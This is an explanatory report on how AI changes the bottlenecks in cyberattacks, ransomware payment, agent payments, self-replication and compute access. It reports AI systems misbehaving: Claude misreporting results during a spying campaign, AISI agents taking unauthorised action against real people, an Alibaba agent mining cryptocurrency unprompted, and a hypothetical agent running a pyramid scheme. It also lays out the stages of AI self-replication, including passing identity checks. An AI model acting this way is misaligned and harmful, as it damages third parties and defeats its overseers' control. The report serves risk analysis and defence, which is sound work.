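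In a hypothetical attack, a skilled team spends 10 hours preparing messages, 60 finding a usable flaw and 30 working inside the network. A model that writes all the messages saves at most 10 hours, however good its writing is. A model that cuts the search for a flaw by nine tenths saves 54 of the 100 hours, so the team could carry out two attacks in the time one used to take. The work inside the network would then be the longest stage, which would give defenders more reason to concentrate on it.

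This approach shows a danger that a success rate may not reflect. A model that only makes a stage cheaper may not change the chance that any one attack succeeds, but it lets the attacker afford more attacks. The cost estimates have to be kept up to date, because experts based them on past attacks, before AI had changed the costs.

The stages of an attack need separate tests. For example, an attacker has to find a weakness and then design a way to use it, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the second ability, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in that ability.

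In Booz Allen's tests, nearly every model could find a flaw the testers had planted in a small program. Finding a real, previously unknown flaw in a large program was much harder. The firm reports that all nine frontier models in one group scored zero, and that only Mythos understood the flaw well enough to use it. Finding real flaws was therefore still a bottleneck for most models in the summer of 2026, and a test that used only planted flaws would not have shown this.

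### Trials with people

The best controlled evidence on how much models help people attack computer systems comes from a trial that AISI commissioned. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the trial, in which 157 people were randomly assigned to work on security challenges with or without AI between September 2025 and January 2026. Like the beginners' trial in biology, it studied people less skilled than experts.

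The results were similar too. People with AI did not do significantly better, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with its help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude models connected to Claude Code (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). But these agents solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance.

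Between the tests, RAND had switched to newer models and given them a harness that let them act on a computer themselves instead of advising a person, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Either way, a trial that finds little uplift because people are bad at using a model's advice is no longer reassuring once they can hand over the whole task. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in biology, where the best models usually did better alone than beginners did with their help. Unlike a biology agent, which would still need someone or something to do the laboratory work, a computer agent can carry out its own plan.

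Earlier trials are harder to interpret. In a trial reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 volunteers at Meta, half of them security experts, spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. Because everyone used the model second, practice could have improved the second result or tiredness could have worsened it. Randomizing the order would have dealt with this problem. The two challenges may also have differed in difficulty.

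*Beyond Automation* avoids this problem by using separate groups. It paired 40 people by their experience of testing networks for weaknesses, then randomly chose one person in each pair to have an AI agent. They used the same agent that had failed to gain a foothold when it worked alone. The design therefore covers a case that RAND's retest does not, in which an agent is not good enough to work alone but could still help someone who knows what to do with it.

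Results from a competition suggest that experience does matter in such cases. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day contest with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams completed more challenges with AI than without it, but less skilled teams did worse with it. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the difference may partly reflect which teams chose it. The contest also took place before the models that solved Zero Energy were available. A beginner who can leave everything to an agent has fewer chances to spoil its work.

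### What people did in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a spying campaign against thirty organisations. By Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and built the software that connected Claude to mostly ordinary security tools, then reviewed Claude's progress and approved the most important steps. Claude did most of the work in between, from examining the targets' systems to sorting the information it obtained.

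Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported results it had not achieved, so people had to check its work. The campaign shows how few hours of skilled labour an attack may need, but those hours went into building the harness and choosing what to steal. A state backed the attackers, and it could use the stolen information without having to sell it.

A case from June 2026 involved much less skill. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes an attacker who breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. Codex is OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, so the attacker did not have to build a harness. Software developers now use such programs every day, so few people would notice a new customer. But the attacker made serious mistakes that the agents did not prevent, and someone who can break into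 a system may still not know how to avoid getting caught.

Poor defences can also make up for an attacker's lack of skill. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the United States Congress's audit office, describes a February case in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services. The attacker used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. AI probably let one person reach more devices, but ordinary precautions would have blocked this route.

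These cases show that low-skilled attackers can now do real damage, which the trial with 157 participants had given little reason to expect. The cases cannot establish how often such attackers succeed, because investigators and reporters hear more about attacks that worked.

An attack may not need a person to choose its target. In July 2026 AISI was running a security exercise in which agents had access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents chose these targets themselves but depended on AISI for almost everything else, including the harness, the computing power and the internet connection. AISI had also turned off some of the safety filters.

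### How quickly defenders act

Attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for flaws, so it matters who gets it first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to a few major technology companies, through its Project Glasswing programme. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the aim as reducing the risks of broad access. In effect, Anthropic was trying to create a short adaptation buffer of the kind that Toner recommends.

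OpenAI did something similar in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company delayed its Astra model after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary models had refused requests from many defenders, because a request to test one's own network can look much like a request to attack someone else's. Checking who the customer is allows a company to help defenders without also helping attackers.

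The head start did not last long. In September only Mythos could complete every stage of Booz Allen's test, but three models could do so when Booz Allen (2026) updated the index on 28 October. By then American companies were restricting their models' use in attacks, but a Chinese model had entered the index in seventh place, and nobody can screen what its users ask for because they can run it on their own computers. Such models still trail the best closed ones by some months.

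Finding a flaw early helps only if someone repairs it and everyone who uses the software installs the repair. Suppose an organisation installs a repair 20 days after its release, and attackers need 30 days from the release to work out how to use the flaw. The organisation is safe from that attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the organisation is exposed for 17 days, even though its software and the speed of its staff have not changed.

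Software makers have begun to repair flaws faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the team behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. This is encouraging, but attacks may rise later, and victims of successful spying may not know about it.

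Officials at Britain's NCSC disagree about how well defenders will do. The agency's annual report says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can watch and change them, but that they will need investment and clear direction to benefit. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, was more pessimistic in September. Chismon argued that attackers can use AI more freely and that attacks will probably grow as automated defences struggle to keep up.

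Both can be right about different organisations. A defender who lets an agent change a hospital's network has to worry that a mistake will interrupt treatment, while an attacker can accept many failed attempts. A large technology company can test such an agent before relying on it, but a hospital with two computer staff may have to wait for someone else to do so. The NCSC says that even state-linked attackers often use flaws for which a patch exists but has not been installed by the victim. Some organisations run software so old that its makers no longer patch it, and a few months' warning will not help them unless they can afford to replace it.

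## Payment systems and identity checks

Someone who breaks into a network to make money has to get paid through *payment rails*, the banks, card networks and cryptocurrency systems that move money. Banks and many other financial companies must verify who a customer is before serving them, which is called a *know-your-customer check*. An attacker may also need to spend money, for example on laboratory supplies or computing power. The history of ransomware and spam shows what happened when it became easier or harder for criminals to get paid.

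### Ransomware before and after cryptocurrency

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. In 1989 Joseph Popp mailed out 20,000 floppy disks carrying the first documented example. Victims were supposed to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. TechTarget's *The history and evolution of ransomware attacks* concludes that Popp probably made little money, given the cost of shipping the disks and how hard it was for victims to pay him.

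Besides the problem of payment, Young and Yung (2017) recall in *Cryptovirology* that specialists could find the key for unlocking the files inside the program itself. In 1996 they had described a version without this flaw and suggested that attackers could demand electronic money. Some people told them that no victim would pay. A workable form of the idea was therefore public for well over a decade before it became a large business.

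In Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life*, Anja Shortland, who studies extortion at King's College London, identifies two things criminals still lacked in 1996: a way to communicate that was hard to monitor and a way to collect money outside financial regulation. Software for anonymous communication provided the first in 2004. Cryptocurrency provided the second, particularly once bitcoin cash machines began appearing in North American cities in 2013. Ransomware came to worldwide attention in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 Young and Yung cited an estimate of $1 billion a year.

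Banks and other financial firms report suspicious payments to FinCEN, the United States Treasury's financial crimes agency. According to FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware transactions in those reports. Secrecy is unlikely to be bitcoin's whole attraction, because anyone can look up a transaction in a public record. A victim can also send bitcoin across a border without a bank's permission, and no bank can reverse the payment.

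FinCEN counted more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments from 2022 to 2024, compared with about $2.4 billion in the previous nine years. Its figures include attempted payments but exclude unreported ones. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, makes a separate worldwide estimate.

| Year | Reported to FinCEN | Traced worldwide by Chainalysis | Share of victims who paid, according to Chainalysis |
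|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | About $734 million | $892 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | Not covered | About $820 million so far | 28.8% |

The apparent fall in ransomware payments from 2024 to 2025 may not be real, because Chainalysis revises its totals as it identifies more payments. Its first count for 2024 was $813 million, slightly less than its first count for 2025. It expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* reports that the company raised its 2022 figure by 24%.

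The share of victims who pay has fallen much more clearly. It was 78.9% in 2022, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, so the percentages imply that about a third fewer victims paid. Larger ransoms offset this, as the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

### Other reasons ransomware grew

Cryptocurrency was available throughout the years after 2013, so it cannot explain every change in ransomware during that time. Shortland describes several. From about 2018, criminals began choosing companies with plenty of cash and negotiating an individual ransom with each. In 2019 they started threatening to publish stolen data, which put pressure on companies that could restore their files from backups. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people worked from home on poorly protected devices. Some governments sheltered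 the criminals, and developers began leasing ransomware to anyone who had gained access to a network.

In the chain of steps set out earlier, criminals' ability to collect the money was close to zero in 1989, so improving the other steps would have achieved little. Once they could collect ransoms easily, each improvement elsewhere could raise the total. Payment was therefore a plausible bottleneck in the early years, but there is only one history to judge from. Young and Yung point out that many people had not even heard of the internet in 1995, so an attacker with a perfect means of payment would still have had few victims to reach.

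Criminals can now hire others to collect their money. *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a Chainalysis estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. That is about a hundred times the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year. Criminals can also buy access to a victim's network, and the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

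Police can still reduce the income. In December 2023 and February 2024, American and British authorities disrupted the two groups that had collected the most in FinCEN's data. Together, these groups had taken more than a quarter of the three-year total. Reported payments fell by about a third in 2024, while the number of incidents fell by only 2%. Chainalysis thinks such operations have split the trade into smaller groups, many of which use poorly made software.

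Payment totals are also a poor measure of harm. The casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom and estimated its losses at more than $100 million. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused over $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced in 2025. An attacker whose goal is damage does not need to collect money, so payment controls mainly restrain those who attack for profit.

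### Following spam to the bank

The trade in goods advertised by spam gives better evidence of what happens when somebody deliberately cuts off payment. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested an idea from research that several of the same people had published the year before. To find out which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace, the earlier team collected links from spam emails, visited the websites, and worked out which belonged to the same sales organisation. It then tried to buy medicines, software and copies of luxury goods. Card companies approved 76 of the 120 attempted purchases, and the team identified 13 banks from the payment records.

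Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. The sellers had few alternatives, because most banks refuse such business or charge a lot for it. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks. The seller could also lose hundreds of thousands of dollars held by the old bank, because banks commonly hold back a tenth of a risky seller's income for three to six months in case customers complain.

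Card networks began to use this weakness in 2011. Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, set stricter conditions for banks that wanted to serve them, and increased its fines. Brand owners could make a test purchase and report the seller, and the card network would find the bank involved and demand that it act. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations and their banks over two years and found that a focused campaign of complaints had "decimated" card sales of counterfeit software.

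Complaints against pharmacies were made less carefully and had less effect. Some organisations closed, while others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and lost orders. Both trades depended on a small number of banks, but this did not guarantee that complaints would succeed. Someone also had to keep finding and reporting the sellers' new accounts.

Sellers of counterfeit goods eventually found new ways to take card payments. McCoy (2016) described intermediaries that specialised in processing these payments and could withstand complaints. He considered them essential to the sellers' continued profits. A market for these substitutes had emerged within about five years, partly because replacing a bank was expensive. The campaigns may still have been worthwhile, since an intermediary for risky sellers might take 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop.

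Ransomware is harder to stop in this way. Visa could threaten a bank with fines or exclusion, but nobody has that kind of control over bitcoin. The closest equivalents are the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and authorities in many countries have to supervise those.

### How AI agents pay

An agent working for an honest user may need to buy a train ticket or pay for data, and several ways for agents to make payments have appeared since 2024. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, describe two broad kinds. One connects the agent to existing cards and bank accounts, as in the products Visa and Mastercard announced in April 2025 that let an agent shop for a customer. The other gives the agent a *wallet*, software that controls cryptocurrency and can send it.

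New standards are meant to make such payments routine. One, x402, lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Another, the Agent Payments Protocol, came from a group of payment companies in 2025 and covers stablecoins and other means of payment. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect agents to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read financial data.

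The choice of payment system affects who can step in when something goes wrong.

| How the agent pays | Who may know whose money it is | Who can stop or reverse a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank account | The bank, which has checked the customer | The bank can freeze the account and often reverse the payment |
| Stablecoin | An exchange or wallet company, if it checks customers | The company behind the coin can sometimes freeze the money |
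| Other cryptocurrency | An exchange or wallet company, if it checks customers | Usually nobody, once the payment has gone through |

Marino and Juels describe an AI agent that tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency and sent about $450,000 worth, and another that was tricked into sending an attacker about $100,000. When an agent pays from a bank account, the victim can at least complain to the bank, and a court has someone to summon. But knowing whose account it was doesn't settle who should bear the loss. The owner gave the instruction, a developer built the model, and another company may have supplied the software that made the payment.

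### Whether access to money is a dangerous capability

Marino and Juels go further and argue that "the mere ability to access" cryptocurrency and smart contracts should count as a dangerous capability. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, the shared record on which a cryptocurrency runs, and it pays out automatically when its conditions are met. Evaluators already treat the ability to acquire resources as dangerous. Marino and Juels think the ability to acquire cryptocurrency is almost the same, because cryptocurrency can buy so many things.

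They describe three ways in which this could make harm by an agent worse. It may be impossible to stop a payment or remove a harmful contract. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent is responsible, or whether an agent is involved at all. Strangers may also be more willing to work for an agent, because the contract guarantees their pay and they don't have to trust anyone. In the main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its savings, and it sets up a pyramid scheme that keeps taking victims' money after the agent has been shut down.

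This argument is based on how the technology works and supported by a few incidents that did limited damage. Marino and Juels acknowledge that exchanges can identify customers, some companies can freeze the stablecoins they issue, and investigators can follow payments in the public record. They also note that users of Ethereum, a large blockchain, once agreed to undo transactions that were supposed to be permanent. A sceptic could add that these are familiar problems with cryptocurrency. Marino and Juels answer that agents can act on a much larger scale than people and may pursue aims that nobody gave them.

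Calling an agent's access to money a capability may assign responsibility to the wrong party. A wallet that an owner gives an agent is a complement to the model, which cannot spend anything without it. The owner or wallet company can set a spending limit, and testing the model alone would not show whether they had. The term "capability" fits better when an agent obtains money by itself. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their agents had, without being told to, started mining cryptocurrency, which means earning it by doing computation.

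Marino and Juels want evaluators to test for both cases. They also propose controls outside the model, such as requiring a second person to approve some payments and building in a way to switch off a contract. These controls would protect against error and theft as well as against an agent with harmful aims.

### Money and identity in tests of self-replication

*Self-replication*, in which a model copies itself onto computers that its developer does not control, would require an agent to obtain resources such as money and computing power for itself. The UK AI Security Institute tests the skills involved with RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models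 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

The five best models of mid-2025 did well at the early stages of replication, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and to keep access to those computers. The institute published these results by stage, so they do not show how models did on identity checks alone. The tasks were simplified versions of real ones, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

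The models tested are now more than a year old. Newer models are far better at working inside computer networks, as the institute's attack tests show, so the later stages may be easier now. If so, checks at the early stages matter more. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of obtaining money, a 0.9 chance of obtaining computing power, and a 0.3 chance of completing each of the two later stages. It would complete all four about 7% of the time. If its chance at each later stage rose to 0.6, it would complete all four about 29% of the time. An identity check that cut its chance of obtaining money to 0.1 would then reduce that to about 3%.

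A complement that models can obtain easily may therefore still be a good place for a control. But the calculation assumes that the agent has to pass the check. An agent may not need to open an account if it already has its owner's money, or to pay for computing power if it takes over someone else's computers.

### Identity checks when forgeries improve

An identity check can fail by accepting forgeries or by refusing honest people. When forgeries get better, a company has to accept more forgeries or refuse more honest people, unless it finds new evidence to check. Suppose a bank receives a million applications, of which 1,000 use forged identities, and its check catches 95% of the forgeries and wrongly stops 1% of honest applicants. The bank lets in 50 forgers and turns away nearly 10,000 honest people. If forgeries improve and the check catches only 70% of them, the bank lets in 300 forgers.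 A stricter check might bring that number back to 50, but if it stopped 5% of honest applicants, the bank would turn away about 50,000 honest people.

Cheap forgeries also allow more attempts. If each attempt is independent and the bank catches 95% of them, someone would need about 20 attempts to have a 64% chance of getting through. If the bank catches only 70%, three attempts would give about the same chance. Banks can limit this by recognising repeated attempts and sharing warnings with one another, but sharing more customer information reduces honest customers' privacy.

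Identity checks should stay effective for longer if they rely on evidence a forger cannot produce, such as a confirmed entry in an official register or years of ordinary account activity, though many honest people lack such evidence, especially migrants and the young. A company can also give new customers small spending limits and watch how they use their accounts, so that one successful forgery does not immediately give full access.

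Even a perfect identity check establishes only who someone is. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases belonged to real institutions, and the sellers of counterfeit goods found intermediaries willing to process their payments. When an AI agent makes a payment, the bank also needs to know whether the customer authorised it. Marino and Juels suggest asking for proof of human approval when a payment looks unusual, but they warn that an agent might persuade its owner to approve without looking closely.

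## Who can get the computing power

An attacker, or an AI agent trying to set up its own servers, may also have to buy computing power. The difficulty depends on the purpose. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, which few companies can afford. Using a finished model once costs a few cents. Making thousands of attempts or running many copies together can cost from a few hundred dollars to far more than an individual could pay.

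### Training, running and running at scale

Leading models cost more to train than GPT-4, which used an estimated $50 million worth of computing power. Most of the necessary chips are in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Money is also unevenly spread. In the newsletter's 8 October issue, Stewart (2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion, compared with about $1 billion for Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models.

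Moonshot trained a strong model without being one of the richest companies, but a billion dollars a year is still far more than most criminal groups can afford. Attackers seldom need to train their own model, because once a company has published one, anyone can download it and improve it for a small fraction of the original cost.

Companies that run models for customers charge by the *token*, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At those rates, a 3,000-token question and a 10,000-token answer together cost about 11 cents.

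Someone who doesn't want a company to see their questions can run an open-weight model privately, but the strongest ones need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes and would need 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Companies instead use specialised AI servers, which Stewart prices at $80,000 to $150,000 each. A small company could afford one or two, and people with less money can rent them by the hour.

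Stewart reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, or nearly 2 billion on a cheaper model. An attacker running a thousand agents would use less than 0.004% of that capacity, but would have to compete with everyone else for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Cloud companies can also notice a large customer more easily than someone who asks a few questions.

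### What more computing power buys

The same model can do better if its user uses more computing power on each problem. The model can reason at greater length before it answers, check its work and start again, or make many attempts so that the user can pick the best.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far models got through The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, using up to 100 million tokens per run. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. Extra spending helps only if the model has some chance of getting past the step where it stalls.

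A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Suppose that a long computer task also costs about $85 per run, that every run has the same independent chance of success, and that the user can recognise a success. The table shows how much the user would have to spend for a 90% chance of at least one success. The last column assumes that costs keep falling as they have over the past three years. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year.

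| Chance that one run succeeds | Runs needed | Cost now | Cost a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | $1,870 | $144 |
| 1% | 230 | $19,550 | $1,504 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | $195,670 | $15,052 |

A person with $2,000 could do only the easiest of these tasks now. A year later they could afford the second, and a year after that the hardest, which would by then cost about $1,160. A state or a rich criminal group could pay for all three now. A capability can therefore exist for a year or two before most people can afford to use it, even if the company sells the model to everyone.

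A cheaper model can cost less overall even if it succeeds less often. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek's chance of success were 0.1%, compared with 1% for Opus, someone could buy the 2,302 runs they needed for about $2,740, a seventh of what Opus would cost. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ.

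Failed attempts against a live target also give defenders more chances to notice. But some tasks already cost little. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which the newer GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, though they thought a stronger model might.

### How far open-weight models trail

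Prices and customer checks restrain people most while a capability exists only in closed models, because the company that runs a closed model can monitor its use and close accounts. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, anyone with enough hardware can use it unobserved. The delay before an open-weight model catches up is therefore part of the time defenders have to prepare.

| Comparison | Estimated lag | Date of estimate |
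|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, best open-weight model | 93 days | December 2026 |
| General benchmarks, best American open-weight model | 177 days | December 2026 |
| General benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Computer security, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Computer security, AISI | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months | August 2025 |

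The first two estimates come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days because 29 more days had passed, so the estimate depends partly on when it is calculated. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

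Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the lag behind what they can do is longer than the lag behind what they sell. This makes little difference to outside attackers, who can't use the private models, but it gives the companies and anyone they warn more time.

The result also depends on the tests. Willison reports that on a different index from the same company, Kimi scored 55 in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI's general index gives a longer lag than Raschka's, with the best open-weight models trailing by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag amounts to eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so models a few months apart can differ considerably in ability.

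Developers can also tune their models to published tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions were private. Open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Old tests can't show a gap once every model gets nearly full marks. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, tries to allow for changes in difficulty by scoring each period's models against that period's best result.

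Ordinary work may reveal weaknesses in AI models that benchmarks don't. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

### The lag in computer security

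Epoch AI uses the same method for security, with an index of cybersecurity tests. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, with a score of 160. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

AISI's estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

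The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the United States government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in computer security at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". This less favorable assessment is compatible with AISI's figure, because the strongest closed models had improved a great deal in the preceding months.

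By September, Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 could match an important part of what Mythos Preview could do. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that the Chinese model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on software by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open weights. Epoch AI's index also still puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. But the timing is close to the independent estimates.

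A developer can also affect the lag on purpose. According to Maier, Moonshot reported that it had measured and reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. The model still had a lot of skill afterwards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which had come out only in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

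There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and security tasks. The model refused none of the sensitive tasks in either field. The lag in biology is in the advice models can give, and someone who receives that advice still needs a laboratory to use it.

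### When frontier performance reaches a home computer

Most of the models in these comparisons are too large for a home computer. In the one estimate for consumer hardware in its list of work on *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Chinese model released in July 2025 with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 on one index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 nearly eight months before. Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as the July 2025 model.

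The estimate rests on four general measures: scientific questions, broad knowledge, an index of several tests, and people's preferences between answers. None of them measures whether a model can finish a long task as an agent. Epoch AI adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

If home computers still trail the best models by six to twelve months, then in December 2026 they could match the best models released between December 2025 and June 2026. That range includes Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026. But the estimate of the lag is more than a year old and did not cover security skills, so it would be risky to conclude that people can now run an equally capable model at home. Agents also use many more tokens than chatbots, and a single graphics card might take so long to finish a run of 100 million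 tokens that renting a server would be more practical.

### Controls on cloud customers and chips

Cloud companies could check the customers who rent computing power from them. In January 2024 the United States Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with computer attacks. Two years later the department had not finalized the rule. It would not have applied to American customers, and the reporting requirement covered only training, which attackers can usually avoid.

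A rule about running models would have to separate a harmful customer from a great many ordinary ones. This is hard because someone who rents one server for a weekend looks like any small software firm, whereas someone who rents thousands of chips for months stands out, and the company has good reason to ask what they are for. An identity check would still help investigators afterwards and could slow a banned customer's return, though forged documents can defeat it, as they do at banks.

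The United States uses export rules to try to control the chips themselves. Since October 2022 it has required licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a broader system that would have limited sales to most countries. It loosened the rules for China in January 2026, when the Department of Commerce agreed to consider applications for some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. That month the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department control remote use of chips, because Chinese companies can rent access to chips abroad that they are not allowed to import.

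Smugglers appear to be getting some chips into China despite the rules. Stewart reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The difference suggests smugglers moved more than $3 billion of chips, which would be at least 20,000 machines at the server prices given earlier. Mismatched trade records do not prove smuggling, but this pattern resembles known smuggling cases.

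Chip controls work best against training and very large operations. China has received about a tenth of the AI computing power added since 2022, and with more, its companies might have caught up further. Yet the best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the leading models, and anyone can run them without any chips being shipped to China. The export rules make almost no difference to an attacker who needs $1,000 worth of computing.

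### Whether chips limit AI-run research

The same three needs matter if AI agents take over AI research. Companies could run very many automated researchers, but each new idea may need an experiment, and large experiments use the same chips as the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan have doubts about self-improvement because of bottlenecks like this.

A hypothetical research team spends 40% of its time thinking and writing code and 60% waiting for experiments. Agents that think and code ten times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. If the tenfold faster agents also chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the project would go almost three times as fast. The dispute is largely about the extent to which better ideas can replace experiments.

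In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether researchers' work can substitute for computing power. In their basic model it could, which would let automated researchers speed up progress even with a limited supply of chips. In a second model, which took into account that experiments have to grow as the best AI models grow, the two were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold progress back. Four companies provide too little data to settle which model is right.

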